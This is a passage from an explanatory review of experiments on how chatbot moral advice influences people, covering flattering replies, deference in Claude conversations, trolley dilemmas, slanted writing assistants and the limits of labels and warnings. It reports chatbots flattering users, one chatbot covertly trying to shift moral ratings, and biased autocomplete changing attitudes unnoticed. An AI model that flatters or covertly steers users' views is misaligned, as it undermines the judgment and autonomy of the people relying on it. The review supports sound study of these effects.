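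The flattering replies were recognisably slanted, though. They mentioned the other person and considered that person's point of view less often than the critical replies did. A user who wants to know whether they owe someone an apology needs to hear about that point of view. Yet participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Companies that train their models on what users like may be strengthening the slant unintentionally.

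The experiments measured the effect immediately after the advice, so they don't show whether it lasts. But an ordinary user can return to the same chatbot after every quarrel, and these repeated conversations might sustain the effect even if the influence of each one fades.

### How often does this happen in ordinary use?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated the conversations to protect users' privacy. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

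The researchers count a value judgment as distorted if it isn't true to the person's own values. This definition doesn't require knowing which moral views are correct, but a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript. The researchers therefore mostly measured the potential for distortion, which depends on how far users hand their moral judgments over to the chatbot. In a moderate case, a user regularly treats the chatbot as the arbiter of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person. In a severe case, a user hands over moral judgment systematically and writes things like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

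Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations has severe potential to distort value judgments. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, would have about 48,000 such conversations daily. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each of the three kinds of distortion studied (of beliefs, value judgments and actions).

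Rates across all conversations also understate the problem in conversations where moral advice is most likely. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, where the rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind was below 1%. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 8%.

These figures measure deference more than misleading argument. A user who defers completely might still get balanced answers. Someone who asks one question about a quarrel and believes a flattering reply might count as a mild case or not at all, although something close to this happened in the flattery experiments.

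The researchers also looked for distortion that had actually occurred. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgments. They relied on signs such as a user later expressing regret, and they warn that the true rates are probably higher. Distorted value judgments are especially easy to miss with this method, because a person who has adopted the chatbot's view will usually think it is correct and have nothing to regret.

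## Are people moved by the reasons or by the recommendation?

Someone who adopts a chatbot's moral view may have found its reasons convincing or may have trusted its recommendation. Most of the experiments described so far can't tell these apart, because the chatbot's replies contained both a recommendation and an argument for it. Researchers can tell them apart by removing the argument. If people are weighing the reasons, a recommendation alone should have much less effect than one with an argument.

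### Advice with the argument removed

An earlier trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues had raised the question of why people would follow a chatbot's moral advice when it is hardly a moral authority. One obvious answer was that it produces plausible arguments. To test this, the researchers ran an experiment on the bridge dilemma in May 2023 with 1,269 participants. They gave some people a recommendation with a short justification and gave others the recommendation alone. They also varied which side the advice took and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor, which made eight groups.

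Adding an argument to the recommendation made no detectable difference to people's judgments. When ChatGPT advised pushing the man, 70% of those who saw its argument thought it right to push him, compared with 77% of those who saw only the recommendation. When it advised against pushing, the figures were 27% with the argument and 23% without it. Giving reasons didn't make people more likely to follow the moral advisor either.

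With at most about 160 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is at least ten percentage points. The justification could have had an effect of several points that the experiment didn't detect. But it can't account for much of the gap of roughly 50 points between people who received opposite advice, because that gap also appeared when the advice came without a justification.

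*Justification optional*, the published version of the study, suggests that advice might offer people an easy way out of a dilemma. Deciding whether to kill one person to save five is unpleasant, and a recommendation lets people decide without working through the problem. That would explain why the moral advisor didn't need arguments either. It also fits the finding by Tamura and colleagues that people who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to change sides. But the researchers inferred this explanation from the lack of a difference between advice with and without arguments, and other explanations are possible.

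### Does it matter who gives the advice?

People usually defer to someone who seems to know better than they do. So if they defer to moral advice, we might expect them to follow a credible adviser more than a dubious one. Landes and colleagues looked for this pattern in two British experiments on everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others.

In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people judged six dilemmas like this on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option). Before each judgment, they read four sentences of advice, which always favoured the selfish option for some participants and the altruistic option for others. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that the adviser was "Frederick Shields,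 who holds a PhD in philosophy".

People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher somewhat more reliable than the chatbot (57.6 versus 51.1 on a 100-point scale), but they didn't follow his advice any more closely. Across four studies in a doctoral dissertation, Wolff likewise found no meaningful difference in how persuasive AI and human advisers were.

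A label is a weak signal of credibility, so Landes and colleagues next let people see for themselves how good the adviser was. In this experiment, 490 people judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then helped "test" a chatbot called AdviceAI by asking it two questions of their own, and it advised them on another dilemma. Finally, they judged the original dilemma again after reading what they believed was AdviceAI's advice on it.

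AdviceAI answered the practice questions sensibly for some participants and was instructed to give useless advice to the others. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the sensible adviser at 38 and the useless one at −33.

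Both groups got the same sensible-sounding final advice, and it worked about equally well in both. According to the coefficients Landes and colleagues report, selfish advice moved people 17.6 points towards the selfish option, whichever version of AdviceAI they had seen. Altruistic advice moved people 6 points in the other direction if the adviser had been sensible and 11 if it had been absurd, a difference that could easily be chance.

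The effects of selfish and altruistic advice were 24 points apart with the sensible adviser and 29 with the absurd one. Despite this null result, the margin of error means a good record might have widened the gap by about 5 points, but probably not by much more.

These effect sizes may not be typical of everyday dilemmas, though. The researchers chose the laptop and car dilemmas because advice had clearly moved people on both in the first experiment. On three of the original six dilemmas, advice attributed to the chatbot had no detectable effect.

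### Good, missing and absurd reasons

People may have paid so little attention to the adviser's record because they were weighing the reasons it gave. That would be encouraging, since an unreliable adviser can still give a good reason. But they may instead have glanced at the final reply, noticed that it looked sensible this time, and deferred to it.

Landes and colleagues designed a third experiment to tell these apart. All 663 participants met the sensible version of AdviceAI, and it gave all of them selfish advice. What varied was the support it offered:

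- **Good reasons.** These were the arguments from the earlier experiments. In the laptop dilemma, AdviceAI pointed out that an extra $100 could pay for future upgrades or education, and that the uncle would probably understand.
- **No reasons.** AdviceAI recommended selling the laptop for more money and then neutrally restated the dilemma, so that the text was about as long as the others.
- **Absurd reasons.** AdviceAI warned that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. It added that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

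The comparison distinguishes three accounts of what people do with advice.

| What people do | Good reasons compared with none | Absurd reasons compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the reasons | More persuasive | No more persuasive, and perhaps less |
| Defer blindly | Equally persuasive | Equally persuasive |
| Defer unless something looks wrong | Equally persuasive | Less persuasive |

Advice without reasons moved people 6.94 points towards the selfish option. Advice with absurd reasons moved them 6.93 points the other way, so blind deference is clearly wrong as a general account. The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues take this as evidence for the account in the bottom row, which they describe as a rule of thumb that the advice "seems good enough".

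On this account, people treat moral advice as they might treat a chatbot's draft of a dull but necessary email. They check that it contains nothing embarrassing and send it, without deciding whether it is the best thing to write. Readers of moral advice check for problems such as incoherence or an obvious mistake. If they find none, they move towards the recommended answer because AdviceAI recommended it. A good record adds little because readers check each reply afresh. Good reasons also add little because a reply can pass the check without them.

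The evidence for the last step is weaker than it looks. The groups given good reasons and no reasons moved 8.4 points combined. They were almost the same size, so if the group given no reasons moved 6.94 points, the group given good reasons must have moved about 9.9. That puts the estimated benefit of good reasons at about 3 points, not zero. The published test statistics imply a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from −1 to 7. At the top of that range, good reasons would double the effect of the recommendation.

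The experiment by Krügel and colleagues makes such a large benefit less likely, since justified advice had no visible advantage there either. Landes and colleagues note that the two teams worked independently and used quite different designs. Together, the studies make it hard to believe that the reasons account for most of the advice's influence, but the reasons may well account for some of it.

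If this is right, the four ways of misleading people aren't equally harmful. The selfish argument about the laptop is slanted in the sense used earlier, because it never mentions that the seller made a promise. Yet it persuaded people at most a little more than a recommendation followed by a neutral restatement that did mention the agreement. For arguments like this, most of the harm would come from the chatbot picking a side arbitrarily, so making the argument more balanced while keeping the recommendation might not help much.

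### An experiment that seems to disagree

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) report in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* that reasons made a large difference. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a person has to answer after hearing several others agree on a different answer. Their 165 participants in Russia judged 18 dilemmas, mostly about sacrificing one person to save five.

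A control group answered without outside influence. Another group answered during a video call with six actors who posed as participants and gave scripted answers. The other two groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI system, though a hidden assistant was playing recordings. One of these groups heard only an answer, while the other also heard one or two sentences of philosophical justification, such as "From the perspective of harm minimization, option B preserves more lives." On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what people normally say.

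The conformity score measured how far people's answers deviated from a set of "predicted" answers, so a lower score meant more conformity. The average score was 1.56 in the group whose AI gave only answers, 1.23 in the group whose AI gave reasons, and 1.12 in the group with a human majority. The difference between the two AI groups was 0.80 standard deviations, which is large. The scores for the AI with reasons and the human majority did not differ detectably.

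In interviews afterwards, people who had been given only the AI's answers, without reasons, tended to dismiss them. One participant wondered whether they had misread a question, reread it, and decided that their own answer was more moral. Others thought the AI needed more training. People who had been given reasons were more likely to credit the AI with knowledge of ethics, and one said it had confirmed whether they were heading in the right direction.

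Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

The way the advice was delivered may have mattered. In the British and American experiments, people read the advice and could reread it. Participants who heard a robotic voice instead might have found a short answer arbitrary, and even a sentence of explanation could have made the voice seem more intelligent. They also had to say their answers aloud straight after the AI, which might have made it more awkward to disagree with an AI that had explained itself. However, hardly anyone in either AI group wrote down a different answer from the one they had spoken.

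The advice that came with reasons was also longer, and a longer message might persuade people by looking more thorough, whatever its content. Landes and colleagues ruled this out by padding the advice that came without reasons. Krügel and colleagues didn't control for length, but still found no advantage for the longer advice. So length alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, unless it matters more in speech than in writing.

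Venerina and colleagues deliberately had the AI give unusual answers to most of the dilemmas. People may reject a bare answer that seems wrong to them, and a principle might make the same answer look respectable. However, bare advice to push the man off the bridge worked well in the American experiment, even though many people find it shocking. Repetition may explain part of the difference, because the American participants received one recommendation and the Russian participants heard a series of odd ones. Someone who hears one strange answer after another, with no explanation, may conclude that the AI is broken.

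The most serious problem is the outcome measure. Venerina and colleagues say that they derived the "predicted" answers from the control group, who had heard no advice. Taken literally, this means a low score indicates that people answered much as they would have without advice. The reported result would then be reversed, and the AI that gave bare answers would have had the largest effect instead of the smallest.

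The researchers may instead have meant deviation from the scripted answers, which they had chosen to oppose the control group's. In that case, their interpretation is correct. The results for the human majority don't show which meaning they intended. In 56% of cases, participants in that group wrote something very different from what they had said aloud, compared with 2.6% in the group whose AI gave reasons and 0.8% in the group whose AI gave bare answers. If the scores come from the written answers, a group that mostly kept its own views in private got the lowest average, which would support the literal reading. If they come from the spoken answers, the low average would be expected, since participants were agreeing with the actors in public.

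Venerina and colleagues define a simpler measure that would remove the doubt, the conformity rate, which is the share of the 12 unusual answers a participant agreed with. But they report the deviation scores instead. They also don't compare the deviation scores of the groups that received advice with those of the control group. Even people who receive no advice differ from one another, so their average deviation would not be zero, and without that figure nobody can tell how much either AI influenced participants.

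Until someone publishes the agreement rates, this experiment shouldn't count for much against the other two. Researchers could easily use written recommendations to test its most interesting suggestion, that reasons matter more when a recommendation is surprising. They could present recommendations ranging from ones most people already accept to ones hardly anyone does, each with and without an argument.

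### Why a bare recommendation might still make people think

Even if reasons add nothing to a recommendation in experiments like these, people may not be deferring, because a recommendation can prompt them to look for reasons themselves. Someone who reads "sell the laptop for more money" can see the case for selling it online, since the recommendation names the advantage and the restatement repeats both prices. If they then decide that the extra $100 matters more than they had thought, they are moved by a reason, even though AdviceAI gave no argument for it.

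The dilemmas make this easy because they state all the important facts. In the earlier bike example, the friend pointed out something you had overlooked. To find out whether people respond to reasons, it would help to use dilemmas whose descriptions leave out a decisive consideration that most people wouldn't think of. If a bare recommendation swayed people as much as one that supplied the missing consideration, deference would be the natural explanation.

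The "good" reasons may also not have been very good. In the first British experiment, people gave the quality of the selfish advice an average rating of 39, against 79 for the altruistic advice. The third experiment used only selfish advice, so it mainly shows that relevant but unimpressive reasons add little, and a strong argument might have had more effect.

Like the study by Tamura and colleagues, the experiment had no group that judged the dilemma twice without seeing any reasons in between. If people drift towards the selfish option when they judge the dilemma again, that drift would account for part of the 6.94 points, and the absurd reasons would have moved people away from that option by more than 6.93 points. The drift wouldn't affect the difference of almost 14 points between the groups.

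That comparison shows that people notice absurdity, but the squirrels are a long way from the kind of bad argument that chatbots are likely to produce. Consider a more plausible argument for selling the laptop online:

> Your uncle would want what is best for you. Getting the higher price is best for you. So breaking the agreement doesn't wrong him.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can wish us well and still be entitled to what we promised them. But the argument is fluent and on topic, and nothing in it suggests that the chatbot has malfunctioned. If people only check that advice seems good enough, an argument like this should be about as persuasive as a sound one, but if they weigh the reasons with any care, it should be less persuasive. Neither team tested such arguments, so the finding that absurd reasons backfire is very weak evidence about how well people resist the unsound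 arguments that matter most.

The backfire looks like an overreaction rather than a sign of good judgment. A terrible argument for selling the laptop online is not evidence that one should sell it to the uncle. After reading about the squirrels, a reader might reasonably trust AdviceAI less and ignore its recommendation, but that would leave their judgment unchanged, not move it 6.93 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this result, however, and rightly advise caution in interpreting it.

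### Is it wrong to defer on moral questions?

Landes and colleagues' worry about deference to chatbots draws on an older dispute in philosophy. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. You could type in the bridge dilemma and learn whether to push the man. Most people see nothing wrong with relying on a map app, but many feel that something is wrong with relying on this one, even if its answers are correct.

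Howell doubts that the trouble with deferring to a moral adviser is only that it is hard to check whether the adviser is reliable. Many non-moral claims are just as hard for a layperson to check, and we accept them from experts without embarrassment. He also points out that deferring to oneself can seem just as odd. If you lost your memory and discovered what you used to call your wife, you should obviously accept that this is her name. But it would be strange to start believing again that abortion is wrong just because you discovered that you used to think so.

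Howell accepts that people should sometimes defer. Young children have to, and an adult might do something terrible by refusing good advice in an emergency. But he argues that needing to defer shows, or can produce, a shortcoming in the person. A good person's moral beliefs are connected to their feelings and habits, and a belief that comes straight from an app is likely to lack these connections.

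He also thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. It seems harmless to rely on a scientist's view of which animals can suffer, even if this changes your mind about eating meat. It is somewhat more troubling to ask a priest how your own values apply to a hard case, such as whether to tell your parents an unwelcome truth. The most troubling case is adopting a new basic value just because the priest holds it. Deferring to advice on the bridge dilemma can't be the harmless kind, because the description already states the facts and leaves only a moral question open.

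Alison Hills, the best-known critic of moral deference, argues that we should aim for moral understanding, not just true moral beliefs. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in their own words and work out what to do in similar cases. If you believe that eating meat is wrong only because a trustworthy friend told you so, you may know that it is wrong, but you can't say why, and you won't know what to think about leather shoes unless you ask again. Hills allows that there are probably situations where deferring is best, but she thinks that normal adults have strong reasons not to.

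Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. Sensible people often ask friends for moral advice, for example when they suspect that self-interest is distorting their judgment, and we usually think better of them for it. The examples that make deference look bad tend to involve someone asking about something obvious. If a man had to ask whether he may torture people for fun, his ignorance would alarm us, but asking would still be better than guessing.

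Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further and argues that deferring can be a duty because, other things being equal, we ought to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. Suppose that you get a certain kind of moral question right 70% of the time and a friend gets it right 90% of the time. Deferring would cut your risk of error from 30% to 10%. If you rely on your own judgment instead, other people will suffer from your extra mistakes. In *Moral Deference*, Enoch calls deferring to an expert in such cases permissible, sometimes admirable and even required.

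Enoch agrees that there is still something fishy about moral deference. He thinks this is because our moral emotions respond to the particular things that make an act right or wrong, such as somebody's pain, and not to rightness or wrongness in the abstract. Someone who has only been told that an act is wrong may sincerely want to avoid wrongdoing but feel nothing about the person it would hurt. On this view, we lack something valuable when we defer, but having it isn't always more important than getting the answer right.

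Both the critics and the defenders of deference accept that it sometimes has drawbacks and is sometimes the best option. They disagree mainly about how often the drawbacks outweigh the benefit, which depends on having a reliable adviser. A chatbot that picks one of two answers at random is right half the time. If you would otherwise be right 70% of the time, deferring to it raises your risk of error from 30% to 50%, so by Enoch's own argument you shouldn't defer to it.

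To follow that argument, people would need a way to recognise a reliable adviser. Howell suggests that you could test an adviser on moral questions you can already judge, then defer to it on harder ones if it does well. Some participants saw earlier advice from AdviceAI, mostly on practical questions, before reading its final advice. This gave them a rough track record to judge it by, but it made no detectable difference to how far they followed the final advice. That would be reasonable if they were weighing the reasons, but Landes and colleagues believe they were deferring. If so, they deferred just as much to an adviser that had recommended potted plants and interpretive dance, and even defenders of moral deference would not recommend doing that.

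## Do people notice the influence, and do labels or warnings help?

People who notice that a chatbot has swayed them could ask a friend or look for opposing arguments. In the first trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

Since the advice clearly changed many judgments, this looks like proof that people overlook its influence, but it proves much less than that. In the bridge dilemma, acceptance of the push was 63% after ChatGPT's argument for it and 25% after its argument against. Suppose that *r*% of people would have accepted it without advice, and that *r* lies somewhere between 25 and 63. The advice then changed the minds of at least (63 − *r*)% of one group and (*r* − 25)% of the other. The average of the two is the same whatever *r* is:

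((63 − *r*) + (*r* − 25)) / 2 = 19

So ChatGPT's advice may have changed only 19% of these judgments, and 20% of participants said they would have judged differently without advice. The two figures are this close partly by chance, because the 20% covers both dilemmas and both named sources. The moral advisor's larger gap on the bridge dilemma (72% against 17%) implies that at least 27.5% changed their minds. Still, participants could have been roughly right about how many of them the advice had swayed.

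Participants seem to have been wrong about which of them the advice had swayed. The researchers used each person's answers to work out the judgment that person claimed they would have made without advice. If people knew when they had been swayed, these claimed judgments would be about the same whether they had read the argument for or against. But the claimed judgments still followed the advice in both dilemmas and with both sources (p < 0.01 in all four comparisons). The advice had a detectably smaller effect on claimed judgments than on actual ones only for the moral advisor in the bridge dilemma.

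Even random answers about ChatGPT's influence should have narrowed the gap between the groups somewhat. If a random 20% of each group had said they would have judged differently, switching their judgments would have changed the rates from 63% and 25% to 58% and 35%, narrowing the gap from 38 points to 23. With only about 100 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a fall of that size. So people's answers may have been as accurate as random ones, but nothing suggests that they were more accurate.

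All these participants knew that they had read a recommendation and which side it took, because the researchers excluded everyone who got this wrong. But they didn't know how it had affected their own judgment. Once an argument has convinced you that pushing the man is wrong, it is difficult to imagine what you would have thought without it.

Participants were more likely to see influence on others than on themselves. Only 67% said that the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice. Krügel and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, and also found that 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. Embarrassment could also explain some of the difference. Someone who suspects that a chatbot persuaded them that killing a man was right may not want to say so, and it is easier to say this about strangers.

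Other evidence that people are unaware of the influence is weaker. Teng and colleagues, whose chatbot hid its aim of changing people's moral ratings, conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt. They base this on the chatbot's ratings for likeability and convincingness, which did not differ significantly from the neutral chatbot's (p = 0.119 and p = 0.434). But people can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is trying to change their minds. Also, with 53 participants, the absence of a significant difference doesn't show that the ratings were equal. Asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their rating, and in which direction, would have been a better test.

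### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked people directly whether they noticed the influence. In the study, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue their text and had been instructed to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant argued in favour of social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

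Independent raters judged that 86% of the assistant's full sentences supported the intended side. Yet when the assistant agreed with a participant's view, only 10% of participants noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. When it opposed their view, 30% noticed, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. The question combined balance and reasonableness, so people who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided had no good way to answer. Even so, most participants didn't object to the slant that the raters found.

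Participants also said whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. About 34% agreed when the assistant shared their view, and about 20% when it didn't. These figures have the same weakness as the 80% in the trolley experiment. A rise from 35% to 45% requires only one person in ten to change their answer, so most people may well not have been persuaded and correctly said so. Someone who only borrowed a useful phrase might also say that the assistant had inspired them.

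The difference between 10% and 30% suggests that people are worst at noticing a slant when they agree with it, which is a concern with flattering advice. But Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their original views at the end of the study, so some people the assistant had persuaded may have misremembered and said they had agreed with it all along.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published a larger study, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The study includes two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

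In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 while writing. These suggestions always favoured testing, and people could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing but saw no suggestions while they wrote. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing and on unrelated topics that disguised the purpose of the study.

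People who wrote with the slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without help. A half-point average shift could mean that half the participants moved one step, or that one in eight went from a firm no to a firm yes. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

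About 30% of participants never accepted a suggestion, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. This group probably included more opponents of testing than the other groups did, so if its members still ended up closer to the model's position, merely seeing the suggestions must have had some effect. However, Williams-Ceci's own wording, that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, could refer to an average over everyone who saw the suggestions.

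In the second experiment, which is closer to the moral questions at issue here, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. Some wrote with suggestions from GPT-4, which leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Their attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the attitudes of people who wrote without GPT-4 did not change.

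Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking, and roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. These denials are stronger evidence that people missed the influence than those in the social media study, because the average shift was larger. But they don't show how many people misjudged the influence on themselves, since a minority whose views changed a lot could account for much of the average.

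### Why might a warning fail?

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the slant before the writing task and debriefed others immediately after it. Neither measure reduced the shift in attitudes, although the researchers had expected people to resist the slant if told about it.

The wording of a warning matters, because telling people to look out for false claims won't protect them from a slanted argument in which every sentence is true. Science News compares the researchers' warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would be a poor defence against slant. But Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that they told people specifically that the AI was going to be biased, or had been, "and nothing helped".

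Perhaps people believed the warning but couldn't use it. To correct for a biased assistant, people need to know which side it favors and how far it has moved their views. They can easily see which side it favors when it suggests that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. Estimating how far it has moved them is much harder, as the trolley participants showed when they tried to say what they would have thought without advice. A debriefing comes after people have read the suggestions, so it can work only if they correct their views afterward.

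Writing may also influence people in a way that warnings don't prevent. Williams-Ceci mentions that people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in their minds. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations. If the first or second is right, a warning might work better for someone who only reads a chatbot's advice on the bridge dilemma, because that person hasn't written anything that could shape their opinion. The failure of these warnings is therefore a reason to doubt that warnings on moral advice would work, but the experiments didn't test that directly.

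Williams-Ceci puts the result more cautiously than Naaman, saying that the warnings "didn't reliably reduce" the influence, so a small benefit is still possible. The team wonders whether warnings would work if they appeared next to each suggestion as people read it.

### Advice from convicted criminals

Companies and regulators often propose labels that name the source of advice, a milder measure than a warning. Naming ChatGPT didn't protect participants in the first trolley experiment, and Krügel and colleagues conclude that the advice had almost the same effect whether the label named ChatGPT or a moral advisor.

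Naming ChatGPT as the source made no significant difference in the switch dilemma (p = 0.622), but the bridge dilemma is less clear. The difference between the moral advisor's 55-point gap and ChatGPT's 38-point gap narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), so naming ChatGPT may have reduced the influence by almost a third or had no effect. The experiment also compared two labels without testing an unlabelled answer, and "moral advisor" may have added authority that an unlabelled answer would lack.

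The same researchers had already tried a much more alarming label in *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022), which reports three experiments from March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Participants imagined having to choose between a friend and a stranger. In one scenario, a recruiter filling a vacancy thinks the stranger is more suitable but feels an obligation to the friend. In another, the choice is about a place on the list for a donated kidney. An adviser said only that favouring the friend was or wasn't ethically acceptable. Participants then marked their choice on a scale from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger).

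In the first experiment, the adviser was described as either an impartial person or an algorithm that imitated impartial people's judgments. Opposite advice shifted answers by about 13 points when it came from the algorithm and about 16 when it came from the person, and the difference wasn't significant. In the second experiment, participants followed the algorithm's advice even though they had learned that nobody knew what it would be based on.

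Researchers told participants that an algorithm giving moral advice imitated convicted criminals, but it still influenced their decisions. In later slides, *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) add that the algorithm had no less influence than an impartial human adviser. When the adviser was a human convict, however, participants decided independently of the advice.

This pattern is hard to defend as a sensible response to reasons. Unlike AdviceAI with its absurd track record, the convict-trained algorithm gave only a verdict, without reasons that people could judge on their merits. If that verdict prompted people to think of their own reasons, a human convict's verdict should have done so equally well.

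Participants may not have considered how imitating criminals would affect an algorithm's advice, because people have far more practice distrusting disreputable humans than distrusting training data. The result for the human convict shows that a label can work if people know what to conclude from it. But both the advice and the decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers analysed only the roughly 80% of recruits who answered a comprehension question correctly.

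Labels don't seem to work better when real money is at stake. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) tested whether advice from a GPT model could lead people to break ethical rules for profit. Among the 1,572 participants, AI advice increased dishonesty as much as human advice did, even when people knew it came from an AI.

### Do people reject moral judgments that they think an AI wrote?

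*The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) seems to show that labels should work. The researchers first collected answers to 60 questions from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Some questions, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer, had no moral content. Others were moral dilemmas, including versions of the switch and bridge cases. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification.

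Another 230 people then each read about 45 of these answers. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with its judgment and with its justification. They earned five cents for each correct guess. They guessed right 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. When the researchers shortened the older model's answers and added typing errors, accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance.

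On dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, like the bridge case, participants agreed more with the AI's answers than with those written by people. But on every type of question, they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias.

Nobody told participants who had written each answer, though, so their belief about the source was a guess, and agreeing with an answer may have led them to guess that a human wrote it. Suppose someone agrees with 50 out of 100 answers and assumes that sensible answers tend to come from humans. They guess "human" for 30 of the 50 answers they agree with and 20 of the 50 they don't. They have then agreed with 60% of the answers they call human and 40% of those they call AI, even though their beliefs about the source had no effect on their agreement. Garcia and colleagues raise the similar possibility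 that people unconsciously credit answers they agree with to a human to avoid siding with a machine.

Labels make people somewhat less favourable to an AI's moral advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested this with dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Participants saw an answer by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the column, and one by GPT-4 in a similar style, and chose the more useful one. The researchers randomly varied whether the answers were labelled. Participants chose GPT-4's answer 53.7% of the time without labels and 46.8% of the time with them.

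A third group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. Meincke and colleagues suggest that seeing good advice overcomes much of people's reluctance to take it from an AI, but they also note that this group was asked whose advice they would want, not which piece of advice was more useful.

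### Distrusting an adviser and following it anyway

These results are compatible with the trolley experiments, because people can prefer one adviser and still be influenced by another. Participants in the *New York Times* study saw a respected philosopher's answer next to the AI's, but someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their partner usually has nothing to compare its answer with. Even if they would rather have a wise friend's advice, they may still come away thinking that their partner was in the wrong.

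The trolley experiment could also have missed a modest effect of labels on judgments. In the study by Meincke and colleagues, labels reduced the share of choices that went to the AI by about an eighth. If naming the source reduced the influence of advice by the same proportion, a 44-point gap between people given opposite advice would shrink to 38 points. With about 100 people in each group, the margin of error on such a comparison is nearly 20 points. So the finding that labels make little difference to moral judgments rules out a strong protective effect, but not a weak one.

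Trust in AI also seems to be a poor guide to who follows its advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies in which 2,604 participants were more averse to artificial moral advisers than to human ones. Those studies concern trust rather than influence. Ikeda found that trust in AI was unrelated to how far people were influenced by advice, but that people who were more afraid of making wrong decisions were more easily influenced by both ChatGPT and experts.

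In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants questioned a robot adviser's grasp of morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet they weighed the same conflict between saving more lives and respecting moral rules as participants with a human adviser did. None described following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better. These accounts may be accurate, but the trolley participants also believed that their judgments were their own, so we can't tell from people's accounts of why they agreed whether the advice influenced them.

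### What might work better?

In these experiments, advice had less influence only when people were given an obvious reason to dismiss it. They disregarded advice from a human convict, and they moved away from a recommendation that AdviceAI supported with fortune-telling squirrels. Neither is much use as a safeguard, because a fluent argument for one side of a real dilemma gives people no such obvious reason to dismiss it.

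As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to an AI. This gives him a record to compare with his later opinion, but it may not stop him from changing his mind. In the study by Tamura and colleagues, about a third of the participants changed sides after committing to an answer.

Krügel and colleagues recommend better digital literacy and suggest, for example, that users ask the chatbot for alternative arguments. They didn't test this, but unlike labels and warnings, it doesn't require people to detect or estimate the influence on themselves. A second answer can supply what a slanted first answer left out. If the chatbot's choice of side was arbitrary, a user who sees it produce an equally fluent argument for the opposite conclusion has good reason to stop treating its recommendation as evidence.

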